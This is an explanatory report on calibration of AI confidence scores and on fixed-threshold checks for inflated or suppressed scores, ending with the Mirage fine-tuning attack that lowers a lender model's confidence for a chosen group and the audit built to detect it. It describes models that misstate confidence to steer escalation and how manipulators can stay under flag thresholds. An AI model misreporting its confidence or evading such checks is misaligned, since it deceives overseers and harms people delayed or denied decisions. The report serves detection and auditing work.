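# Inflated and suppressed confidence scores in AI outputs, and detection by fixed thresholds

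## What a confidence score is and how systems act on it

A confidence score is a number, from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100%, that an AI system gives as the chance that one of its outputs is correct. Image classifiers, document readers and language models all produce these scores, and other software uses them to decide what to do with the output. Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores*, the guidance for a service that reads forms and invoices, gives the usual interpretation, which is that a score of 0.95 means the extracted value is likely right 19 times out of 20. Customers can use the score to decide whether to accept a value automatically or have a person check it.

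A steel-inspection prototype in *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) works this way. A neural network takes a photograph of a steel surface and assigns it to one of six defect types, such as scratches or pitting. If the network's top score reaches 0.90, the software acts without asking anybody: it accepts, reworks or rejects the piece, depending on a severity setting. Below 0.90, the image goes to a human inspector. (The prototype also requires the top score to lead the runner-up by at least 0.10, but this condition never matters at these settings. If one class has 0.90, the others share the remaining 0.10, so the lead is at least 0.80.)

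Inflation means pushing a score above what the evidence supports. Suppose the network mislabels an image and would normally score it 0.70, which sends it to an inspector who might catch the error. If the score is raised to 0.95, the piece goes to rework or scrap under the wrong label without review. Suppression means pushing a score below what the evidence supports. If an image that deserves 0.97 gets 0.60, it goes to the inspector even though its label is correct, and the factory pays for an unnecessary review. In a system that judges loan applications, that review would also keep an applicant waiting.

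Inflating or suppressing a score doesn't change the label, so an accuracy test can't detect it. The network got 268 of 270 test images right, and it would still do so if every score were inflated or suppressed. A change in the score affects what happens to the piece only if it crosses the threshold, as a move from 0.89 to 0.91 does. The larger move from 0.91 to 0.99 has no effect.

When a confidence score is too low, a system can abstain (withhold the answer) or escalate (pass the case to a person or a stronger model). *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) analyses escalation to a stronger model, in which the answer from a model that uses less compute stands only if its top probability clears a threshold. Escalation to people is already used at scale. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) converts employers' written descriptions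 of workplace injuries into standard codes, and its software assigns a code whenever its confidence exceeds a preset threshold. According to BLS's *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*, the software assigned 26% of occupation codes for 2014 and about 92% of all codes for 2021–22. A deployed video-labelling system described in *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) accepts a label directly if the model is highly confident. Otherwise a human annotator also labels the video, and a second human decides if the two disagree.

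### Where the number comes from

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts 27 methods of estimating a language model's confidence by source: token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, and the model's own statement of its confidence.

Computed confidence comes from the probabilities. A classifier produces one raw number $z_k$ for each class, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that sum to 1:

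$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The largest $p_k$ serves as the score. A language model instead assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given everything before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but long answers then score badly just for being long, so researchers often take the geometric mean over the $T$ tokens:

$$c = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)^{1/T}$$

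A score based on the probability of an answer's words measures how likely the model was to produce those words after that particular prompt, not how likely they are to be true. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four question sets and measured the probability of each answer after different prompts, without changing the answer itself. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The same share of answers was correct in both cases. A threshold tuned on one prompt would therefore be close to meaningless on the other.

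Stated confidence is a number the model writes when asked how sure it is. It can be collected from any model, including commercial ones whose providers don't release token probabilities. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and asked each for a probability from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave nearly all its answers a probability either near 25%, the chance of guessing right among four options, or between 80% and 100%. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) treats such bunching in small models as a measurement failure and screens for it before attempting calibration.

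The remaining source is agreement. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) run a model $K$ times on the same question and take the share of runs that gave the most common answer. This signal is coarse, since with two runs the score can only be 0.5 or 1. It also fails when a model repeats the same mistake, because a consistent wrong answer scores as high as a consistent right one. The video-labelling team decided against replacing the human annotators with extra models because a second or third model often returned the same label as the first.

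Scores from all three sources can count as self-reported confidence, meaning a score that comes only from the model or provider being judged. Computed confidence can look more objective than it is. If a provider calculates a probability on its own servers, the customer has to trust the provider to report it accurately. Agreement is a bit better because customers can count the repeated answers themselves, but those answers still come from the model being judged.

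### Calibration and the confidence gap

A score is calibrated if answers given 80% are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that calibration is a property of a population of answers. A single score of 0.95 is therefore not enough to check it. The check requires a batch of answers, a score $p_i$ for each, and a record $y_i$ that is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

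The simplest measure is the confidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)$$

A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative gap means underconfidence. Claude Opus 4.6 had a negative gap in all four question categories that ffrench-Constant and colleagues used, so a pipeline built on it would tend to trigger more human review than necessary.

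The weakness of $G$ is that errors in opposite directions cancel. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by sorting answers into $B$ bins of similar confidence, taking the size of the gap in each bin, and averaging with weights for the number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{conf}(b) - \text{acc}(b)\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and conf and acc are the bin's mean confidence and accuracy. Take 200 answers in two bins:

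| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 0.95 | 80 | 0.80 | +0.15 |
| Low | 100 | 0.60 | 75 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| All | 200 | 0.775 | 155 | 0.775 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.15, even though the overall gap is zero. If every score in the high bin is at least 0.90, a pipeline with a 0.90 cut-off sends out all 100 answers in that bin. Based on their scores, about 5 should be wrong, but 20 are.

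ECE averages over all requests, so it can hide poor calibration on particular kinds. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested classifiers on user requests in English and Portuguese. One multilingual model had an ECE of 0.045 on Portuguese overall, but 0.312 on requests about dates and times. Some of that difference is probably small-sample noise, since a category needed only 30 requests to count, but noise is unlikely to explain all of it. ECE also depends on how many bins the evaluator chooses. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* used 15, while ffrench-Constant and colleagues used 10.

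Anyone setting a cut-off for a current language model will usually have to measure the model's calibration themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Why a calibrated score can still be useless

A model that attaches 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time has a gap of zero and an ECE of zero, but its scores don't help the steel factory choose which images to inspect. A cut-off of 0.90 sends every image to the inspector, a cut-off of 0.70 sends none, and no setting in between picks out the images the model is more likely to get wrong.

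The missing property is ranking, and its standard measure is AUROC. For confidence scores, this is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model that always reports 0.7 produces only ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. A model that scores every right answer above every wrong one has an AUROC of 1. The classifiers in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.96. Even among the 728 Portuguese answers with the maximum score of 1.00, four were wrong.

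AUROC has the opposite weakness from ECE, because it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Subtracting 0.15 from every score in the steel factory would not change the order of the images, so AUROC would stay the same. But no score could then exceed 0.85, so none would reach the threshold and the whole day's production would go to the inspector.

This also limits what recalibration can do. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that a correction which preserves the order of the scores can't improve the choice of which answers to accept. If a system accepts its most confident 60% of answers, it accepts the same ones before and after the correction. In the paper's image-classification experiments, temperature scaling, a common correction that divides the raw class scores by a single fitted number, cut ECE substantially but left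 the quality of that choice largely unchanged. Fixing the scale still matters for a system with a fixed cut-off because it changes how many answers pass, but it can't separate a right answer from a wrong one with the same score.

Ranking answers better requires better information. Del and colleagues measured this on three open reasoning models. In mathematics, a single stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.71. Averaging stated confidence over eight runs raised it to 0.81. Combining stated confidence with agreement between the runs' answers reached 0.84 with only two runs, apparently because the two signals catch different mistakes.

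A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it will need. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that audit patient records and return a verdict with a stated confidence. The system then either accepts the verdict or escalates it to a clinician. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%, but to reach a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%.

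### Decision thresholds and flag thresholds

The 0.90 in the steel factory is a decision threshold, the score at which the system changes what it does. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) sets out a principled rule for choosing one, which goes back to C. K. Chow in 1957. Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and a referral to a person carries a loss of $c$. Sending out an answer that is right with probability $p$ has an expected loss of $1-p$, so the system should send it out when $1-p \le c$, or $p \ge 1-c$. A threshold of 0.90 therefore makes sense if a referral is a tenth as bad as an error.

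The rule assumes that the score is the probability $p$. In the two-bin example, the high bin was wrong 20% of the time, so each answer sent out cost 0.20 on average, while a referral would have cost 0.10. All 100 of those answers should have gone to a person. The low bin was just as badly calibrated, but this did no harm because answers with 75% accuracy should have gone to a person anyway.

A flag threshold sets how far a reported score may sit from a reference value (measured accuracy, a second signal or an earlier baseline) before a check reports the score as suspect. Decision and flag thresholds are easy to confuse because both are numbers between 0 and 1, but one can be crossed without the other. Suppose the decision threshold is 0.90 and the flag threshold is 0.10. If the reference value is 0.93 and the system reports 0.88, the difference of 0.05 is too small to flag, yet the answer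 goes to human review instead of being released automatically. If the reference value is 0.50 and the system reports 0.70, the check flags the score, but the answer would have gone to human review either way.

### Miscalibration and manipulation

A confidence score can be badly wrong through honest miscalibration, without anyone intending it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that language models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after their initial training, and that later training on instructions and human preferences makes calibration worse even when accuracy improves. A score is manipulated when a person or an incentive changes it because of what the system will do in response.

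A deliberate drop in confidence scores can look identical in the data to an innocent one. For 2023, the share of injury codes that BLS's software assigned automatically fell from about 92% to 81%. BLS had expected this because it had switched to a new coding scheme, and some of the old training data didn't map cleanly onto it. An operator who quietly lowered the scores on a tenth of the cases could produce much the same drop.

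If honest miscalibration is stable, a team can measure it on past cases and correct for it. This works less well against manipulation, because a manipulator can choose cases that the measurement barely covers. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and someone lowers its scores by 0.40 on 2% of inputs. The overall expected calibration error (ECE) rises by at most 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008, which would probably go unnoticed, but the people affected may never get an automatic answer again.

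Four parties can move a score, and the owner has the most direct access. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) demonstrates a fine-tuning method that lowers a model's confidence to a chosen level in a chosen region of inputs without changing its accuracy. An outsider must work through what the owner doesn't control, such as the fine-tuning data or the input. Kim and Kang weren't staging an attack, but a change from 0.149 to 0.732 with every answer fixed suggests that whoever writes the prompt can move scores substantially.

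Training can shift confidence scores without anyone intending it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Training towards those benchmarks therefore rewards confident guessing. This is a borderline case because the inflation is unintended but systematic, so it won't average out the way random error does.

If a model's reward depends on whether its answer is accepted or escalated, the confidence score it reports affects its reward, and training can favour whichever score leads to the highest reward. This can most obviously happen with stated confidence, because the model writes that number the same way it writes the rest of its answer.

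## Flagging a confidence score that differs from a reference value

The simplest way to look for inflated or suppressed scores is to flag any score that crosses a fixed limit or differs too much from a reference value. This report distinguishes four versions of this check, which differ mainly in what the checker needs besides the score.

| Check | Flags when | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
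| Score cut | the score itself is above or below a set value | only the score |
| Second-signal check | the score is too far from another confidence score for the same answer | token probabilities, repeated answers or another estimate |
| Baseline check | scores have moved too far from an earlier period | saved scores from a period the checker trusts |
| Labelled-answer check | mean confidence is too far from accuracy | a batch of answers marked right or wrong |

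Only the labelled-answer check measures calibration directly. *Confidential Guardian* builds on it in its calibration audit of a lender. The other three checks take less work because nobody has to mark answers, but they are worse at distinguishing manipulation from innocent causes.

### Easy questions and single answers

A fixed threshold can't distinguish an inflated score from a high score on an easy input. The steel-inspection network got 268 of 270 images right, so most of its scores should be close to 1. A rule that flags scores above 0.99 would mostly flag justified scores, and it would miss a score that someone had raised from 0.70 to 0.95.

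Score cuts work even worse on stated confidence from small models. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five open models for a number from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of the 15,000 responses were 90 or higher, so a cut at 90 would flag 87% of them. Flagging low scores is also a problem, since a low score may just reflect a hard question. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) tests low reported belief as a sign of a knowingly false answer, which hard questions complicate in the same way.

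To tell an inflated score from a high score on an easy question, the checker needs a batch of similar answers to measure how often they are right. Suppose a system reports 0.70 for one answer, and the check flags any score that differs from accuracy by more than 0.10. If the answer is right, its accuracy is 1 and the gap is −0.30. If it's wrong, its accuracy is 0 and the gap is +0.70. The check flags the score either way, even if the system is perfectly calibrated. At a reported 0.95, the check flags only wrong answers, which make up 5% of a calibrated system's answers at that score.

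An inflated confidence score can be detected without labels when the question is built so that the right confidence is known in advance. In *TypedBench*, Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) removed a line from support tickets so that two priority levels fitted equally well. No model should then put much more than 0.5 on either level. Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option it's given, put an average of 0.89 on its top choice. That is too high, though it only shows how Jev behaves on tickets like these.

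### How many labelled answers are enough

Suppose a calibrated model reports 0.95 for each of 20 answers. The number of wrong answers $W$ then follows a binomial distribution with an error rate of 0.05 (assuming the errors are independent), and the chance of three or more is

$$P(W \ge 3) = 1 - 0.95^{20} - 20(0.05)(0.95)^{19} - 190(0.05)^2(0.95)^{18} \approx 0.075$$

Three wrong answers out of 20 give an accuracy of 0.85, which is 0.10 below the expected 0.95. A check that flags gaps of 0.10 or more therefore wrongly flags about 7.5% of 20-answer batches from a well-calibrated model. With 200 answers, the same gap requires at least 30 wrong answers when 10 are expected, and the chance of that is roughly one in ten million.

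How often a fixed threshold gives the wrong result depends on the standard error of the measured accuracy, which is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$ for true accuracy $a$ and $n$ answers. At a true accuracy of 0.95, the standard error is 0.049 with 20 answers and 0.015 with 200, so a threshold of 0.10 is about two standard errors with 20 answers and more than six with 200. Readers therefore need the sample size as well as the threshold to judge how often the check will be wrong.

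Checking more answers doesn't help much if the true gap equals the threshold of 0.10. Suppose the reported score is 0.95 and the true accuracy is 0.85. The check flags the score 60% of the time with 20 answers and 53% of the time with 200, because the measured gap is about as likely to fall below 0.10 as to reach it. If the true accuracy is 0.80, the check flags the score 79% of the time with 20 answers and about 97% of the time with 200.

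Passing the check is also weak evidence when the batch is small. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* gives the minimum number of answers needed for a related problem, showing that accuracy exceeds a target. If an evaluator starts from a uniform prior (every accuracy equally likely) and every answer is correct, it takes at least 58 answers to be 95% sure that accuracy is above 0.95, and at least 298 to be 95% sure that it is above 0.99.

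Repeating a check makes false flags accumulate. A team that tests 20 new answers every week at a 7.5% false-flag rate should expect about four false flags a year, and has a 98% chance of at least one. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, proposes a monitor that avoids this. It compares each new outcome with the model's prediction and ranks the result among all results so far. If calibration is stable, every rank is equally likely. The monitor bets on which ranks will come up, using past ranks as a guide, and multiplies its stake by the payoff each time. It raises an alarm if the stake reaches 20 times its starting value. While calibration is stable, the bets make no profit on average, so the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring runs.

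Farran's monitor detects changes, so it would miss manipulation that inflated the scores from the first day. It was also substantially slower to detect changes that affected only some inputs, the kind a careful manipulator would probably make.

### Opposite gaps cancel in a pooled figure

A large sample can still hide a large problem if some scores are too high and others too low. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, found a clear case in Laya, an open-weight model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They tested it on 1,065 synthetic items, mostly customer-support messages, and grouped these by type of question:

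| Question type | Items | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of 3–5 options | 681 | 0.687 | 0.633 | −0.054 |
| Choice of 12 options | 270 | 0.722 | 0.947 | +0.225 |
| Rating on a scale | 89 | 0.584 | 0.667 | +0.083 |
| Yes or no | 25 | 0.960 | 0.843 | −0.117 |
| All | 1,065 | 0.694 | 0.721 | +0.027 |

A check with a flag threshold of 0.10 would not flag the pooled gap of +0.027. But 240 of the 270 twelve-option items had scores above 0.8, and the gap for those items was about +0.23. A gap does the most harm in that range because decision thresholds tend to fall there. A rule that accepts answers scored 0.90 or above would have accepted 34% of all items, and 16% of the accepted answers would have been wrong.

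Part of the cause was a temperature setting in a configuration file. Laya divides its raw scores by this temperature before turning them into probabilities, and a lower temperature pushes the top probability towards 1 without changing which option ranks first. For questions with 11 or more options, the file set the temperature to 0.1006, which the software raised to its minimum of 0.5. Khan and Misri's fits suggest the right value was between 1.1 and 2.1, depending on how they treated probabilities that had been rounded to zero. I see no reason to think anyone intended this, but an owner who wanted to inflate scores on one type of question could do so by lowering the temperature.

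Each group's scores needed a separate correction. When Khan and Misri fitted one temperature to all the items, the pooled expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.073 to 0.173, because the twelve-option scores needed lowering and the scores for three to five options needed raising. Fitting one temperature per group lowered it to 0.039. The rule that accepts answers at 0.90 or above then accepted 29% of items, and 5.8% of those were wrong. The average of the four groups' ECEs fell from 0.143 to 0.073 when fitting and test items came from the same mix, but only to 0.099 on new material, when Khan and Misri held out a whole test set. A language model wrote and labelled the items, so the exact figures may not apply to real support messages.

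Splitting the data into groups reveals gaps that cancel out overall, but smaller groups give noisier estimates. The yes-or-no group, with only 25 items, has a gap of −0.117, which a 0.10 threshold would flag. Khan and Misri simulated perfectly calibrated scores for each group and recorded the ECE that chance alone produced. The yes-or-no group's actual ECE was 0.154, below the simulated 95th percentile of 0.195, so the flag could easily be noise. Sharma and colleagues use the same idea when they report each model's ECE as a multiple of the average ECE a perfectly calibrated model would have on the same scores.

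There's no natural point at which to stop splitting the data into smaller groups. Within Laya's group of three to five options, the gap ran from −0.22 on Japanese text to +0.15 on Arabic. But a checker who tests 20 groups of 20 answers, each with a 7.5% chance of a false flag, has a 79% chance of at least one. It makes sense to choose the groups in advance, based on where someone would have a reason to inflate or suppress the scores.

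### When two confidence signals disagree

A second-signal check avoids the need for labels by comparing two confidence scores for the same answer. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, collected the data for such a comparison on 500 medical exam questions. They removed the correct option from each question and replaced it with "insufficient information", which then counted as the right answer. Four of their five models provided both stated confidence and a token-based score, which is the probability of the chosen option's letter:

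| Model | Stated | Token-based | Accuracy | Stated minus token-based | Stated minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.863 | 0.883 | 0.382 | −0.020 | +0.481 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.871 | 0.913 | 0.368 | −0.042 | +0.503 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.970 | 0.280 | 0.156 | +0.690 | +0.814 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.998 | 0.657 | 0.238 | +0.341 | +0.760 |

The paper's discussion presents LLaMA's gap of 0.814 as the result of comparing 0.970 with 0.280. Those two numbers differ by 0.690. The 0.814 is stated confidence minus accuracy, 0.970 − 0.156, which is the confidence gap as defined earlier. (Another table in the paper gives LLaMA's mean stated confidence as 0.963, but a difference of 0.007 doesn't affect the argument.)

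Comparing stated confidence with a token-based score, at a flag threshold of 0.10, would flag LLaMA and Mistral but pass both GPT-4o models. GPT-4o's stated confidence was 0.48 above its accuracy, but the check would miss this because its token-based score was also far too high. LLaMA's token-based score was much closer to its accuracy than its stated score was, but labels are needed to determine this. Without them, a difference of 0.690 between the two scores could equally come from an inflated stated score, a suppressed token-based score, or some of each.

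Token-based scores are not reliable enough to serve as the reference value, because they depend heavily on how the evaluator measures them. Kim and Kang changed only the prompt and found that the average token-based score was below accuracy in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set after a bare question, but above accuracy in all 20 after the prompt that had produced the answers. Changing the prompt also reversed which of the two signals had the lower ECE in eight combinations. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found that their choice of how to normalise token probabilities changed ECE by 0.149 on average, more than the 0.10 flag threshold.

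Confidence scores also often differ from a reference value without being deliberately inflated or suppressed. On a hard ten-option benchmark, Karmakar and Chatterjee's five main models stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above their token-based scores. One likely reason is that the two signals measure different things. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that altering a model's internal state at the point where it produces the first word of its answer had no effect on the confidence it later stated. If stated confidence were a readout of the answer's token probabilities, the alteration should have changed it.

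Asking the model again in a different format doesn't provide a stable reference either. Ghosh and colleagues elicited confidence as a number, as one of five verbal labels, and as a decision to answer or pass. The rank correlations between these formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. In the answer-or-pass format, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer lost 2, so answering was the better choice whenever the chance of being right exceeded two thirds. Even so, the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

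Disagreement between the signals is more useful for choosing which answers to label. A checker able to label 200 answers could choose 100 where the signals disagree and 100 at random. The random sample matters because both signals can be wrong together, as with GPT-4o.

### When scores move away from an earlier baseline

A baseline check compares today's scores with scores from an earlier period, but the questions may have changed in between. If a factory starts producing a steel grade whose defects are harder to recognise, scores should fall, and the check would wrongly flag the drop as suppression. The check can also miss inflated scores. On ordinary exam questions, Tahermazandarani and colleagues measured a mean stated confidence of 0.909 for GPT-4o and an accuracy of 0.784. After they removed the correct options, accuracy fell by 0.402 but confidence fell by only 0.046, which a 0.10 limit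 on the change in confidence would not have flagged.

Asking the model the same questions each time removes the first problem. Sharma and colleagues ran a fixed set of 200 items at the start of each session with Jev and compared the results with the last run they had accepted. A team that copies this should probably keep the original run as a second baseline. Otherwise a 0.10 threshold would miss ten successive shifts of 0.02, which add up to 0.20.

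Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use an even smaller probe. They send the single letter "x" to a hosted model, request one token of output, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary between identical requests, so the method averages several requests from each period and tests whether the averages differ by more than random reshuffling would produce. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The method deliberately doesn't distinguish between causes, so new hardware, a software update or a manipulated model can trigger it. It would also miss an owner who leaves the model unchanged and edits selected customers' scores afterwards.

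Sample size matters here too. A common measure of change is the population stability index (PSI), which sorts values into bins and compares the share in each bin, $q_b$, with its share in the baseline, $p_b$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}(q_b - p_b)\ln\frac{q_b}{p_b}$$

A standard rule raises an alarm when the population stability index (PSI) exceeds 0.2. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested this rule on 30 days of census data drawn from an unchanging source, so every alarm was false. The rule raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100 records, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200. Chance explains much of this, because with $n$ records, $B$ bins and a large baseline, it alone produces an average PSI of about $(B-1)/n$, which is 0.18 for ten bins and 50 records. Singh also monitored 14 features, which created more opportunities for a false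 alarm. Singh's data were inputs rather than confidence scores, but the formula is the same for both.

### Choosing the flag threshold

A sensible flag threshold depends on how common manipulation is and what each kind of mistake costs. Let $\pi$ be the share of batches with manipulated scores, $C_F$ the cost of investigating an honest batch, and $C_M$ the cost of missing a manipulated one. Flagging a batch is worthwhile when

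$$\frac{P(\text{observed gap} \mid \text{manipulated})}{P(\text{observed gap} \mid \text{honest})} > \frac{C_F}{C_M}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

The left side measures how much better manipulation explains the gap than honest scoring does. The right side rises as manipulation becomes rarer or investigations become more expensive.

Suppose 1% of batches are manipulated and a miss costs ten times as much as a needless investigation. The right side is then 0.1 × 99 = 9.9. Suppose also that honest answers with a score of 0.95 are right 95% of the time, and manipulated ones are right 85% of the time. With 20 answers, the ratio first exceeds 9.9 at four wrong answers, which is a gap of 0.15. With 200 answers, it does so at 21 wrong answers, a gap of 0.055. For 10,000 batches, of which 100 are manipulated, the results are:

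| Answers per batch | Flag threshold | Manipulated batches caught | Honest batches flagged | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | – | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 60 | 747 | about 1,150 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 35 | 157 | about 800 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 53 | 0 | about 470 |
| 200 | 0.055 | 97 | 12 | about 40 |

In the cost column, a needless investigation counts as 1 and a miss as 10, and labelling is not included. With 20 answers per batch, the 0.10 threshold is worse than having no check. It flags only 7.5% of honest batches, but these are so much more common than manipulated ones that 93% of its flags are false. With 200 answers, the same threshold is too lenient and misses nearly half of the manipulated batches.

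The table understates the difficulty because it is based on the assumption that honest scores are perfectly calibrated. Sharma and colleagues found calibration errors above the chance level for almost every model and question they tested. If an honest model has a true gap of 0.12, a 0.10 threshold becomes more likely to flag it as the sample grows. Extra labels reduce sampling noise, but they don't help distinguish honest miscalibration from manipulation.

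A better approach is to measure how large gaps get in batches that the checker has good reason to trust. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) uses a procedure for detecting machine-written text that also works here. With 200 trusted batches and a target false-flag rate of 1%, the checker flags a new batch only if its gap exceeds the third largest trusted gap, a threshold that at most two of the trusted batches exceed. The false-flag rate on new batches may differ, and the method fails if someone was already manipulating scores during the trusted period.

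The trusted batches also have to resemble the new ones. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* set a decision threshold for Jev on English requests so that 95% of accepted answers would be right. The threshold met that target in only 8 of 51 other language settings. A flag threshold fitted on English data would probably work about as badly in other languages.

A manipulator who knows a fixed threshold can also keep changes to scores below it. If gaps below 0.055 pass, a provider can raise scores from 0.87 to 0.91 and move those answers across a decision threshold of 0.90 without triggering a flag. A checker needs about 460 labelled answers with scores near 0.91 for a gap of 0.04 to equal three standard errors. Labels just above the decision threshold are therefore more useful than labels from a random sample of all scores.

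## A lender that lowers confidence for chosen applicants

A lender that turns down too many people from one group may attract a regulator's attention. *Confidential Guardian* describes a less visible way to exclude them. The lender trains its model to give those applicants low confidence scores, and its software then handles them like any other low-confidence case, withholding a decision and requesting a manual review or more paperwork. Some of them will give up. The lender has few refusals on record and can defend each delay as caution.

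The lender is hypothetical, but the paper implements the attack, called Mirage, and tests it on five datasets. The paper shares its name with the audit it presents for detecting the attack.

### How Mirage lowers a score without changing the answer

The lender starts with an ordinary model and calibrates it with temperature scaling. It then chooses a target group $G$ and fine-tunes the model with a loss that treats the group differently from everyone else:

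$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}[x \notin G]\,\big(-\log f(y \mid x)\big) + \mathbb{1}[x \in G]\;\mathrm{KL}\big(f(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,t_\varepsilon(\cdot \mid x, y)\big)\Big]$$

Here $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the true label $y$ for applicant $x$. Outside the group, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, which is lowest when the true label gets a probability of 1. Inside the group, it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from a target distribution $t_\varepsilon$. With $C$ classes, the target probabilities are

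$$t_\varepsilon(\text{true label}) = \varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}, \qquad t_\varepsilon(\text{each other label}) = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}$$

For a loan model with two classes (repaid or not) and $\varepsilon = 0.20$, the true label's target is 0.20 + 0.80/2 = 0.60, and the wrong label's is 0.40. If the original model gave a score of 0.94 to an applicant who will repay, the KL term is 0.94 ln(0.94/0.60) + 0.06 ln(0.06/0.40) ≈ 0.31. The term falls to zero at a score of 0.60 and rises again below that, so training pulls the score towards 0.60. The model still predicts repayment, but if the lender's decision threshold is 0.80, this applicant now goes to manual review.

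With more classes, the score can drop much further. One of the paper's image models has 20 classes, and $\varepsilon = 0.15$ gives the true label a target of 0.1925 and every other label 0.0425. The true label still scores far higher than any other, but its confidence score would fall below almost any decision threshold.

An owner can also make the doubt look more natural by spreading it only over labels that people might confuse. If the model predicts a quantity, the owner can instead widen the error margin around the prediction.

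### Why an accuracy audit misses it

Mirage barely affects the predicted labels, so an accuracy audit has almost nothing to find. These are the accuracies before and after the attack:

| Dataset and task | Target group | Share of data | Accuracy overall (%) | Accuracy in group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian: synthetic points, 3 classes | a rectangle inside one class | 5.3% | 97.62 → 97.58 | 100 → 100 |
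| CIFAR-100: photos, 20 classes | willow trees | 1.0% | 83.98 → 83.92 | 91.98 → 92.15 |
| UTKFace: faces, 12 age bands | white men | 22.9% | 56.91 → 56.98 | 61.68 → 61.75 |
| Credit: loan repaid or not | under 35, credit score below 600, home-improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.71 → 91.78 | 93.61 → 93.73 |
| Adult: income above $50,000 or not | married people in professional specialty jobs | 8.4% | 85.02 → 84.93 | 76.32 → 76.25 |

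No figure changes by more than 0.17 percentage points. Breaking accuracy down by group doesn't help either. On Credit, the model is more accurate for the targeted applicants than for applicants in general, so a regulator comparing the two would see nothing to worry about.

### How Confidential Guardian works

The attack does leave a trace in the calibration. If the model gives the targeted Credit applicants 0.60 and is right about 94% of them, their confidence gap is about −0.34. Confidential Guardian looks for gaps like this without revealing the model to the auditor:

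1. The lender commits to its model. A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope: the auditor can't read what is inside, and the lender can't swap it later.
2. The lender runs the model on a reference dataset, a set of cases with known right answers, and proves that each score came from the committed model.
3. The protocol sorts the cases into bins of equal width by score. For each bin $b$ it keeps three hidden totals: the number of cases $n_b$, the sum of their scores $p_i$, and the number the model got right.
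4. It checks every bin against a public flag threshold $\alpha$:

$$\Big|\sum_{i \in b} y_i - \sum_{i \in b} p_i\Big| \le \alpha\, n_b$$

5. The auditor learns only whether all the bins passed.

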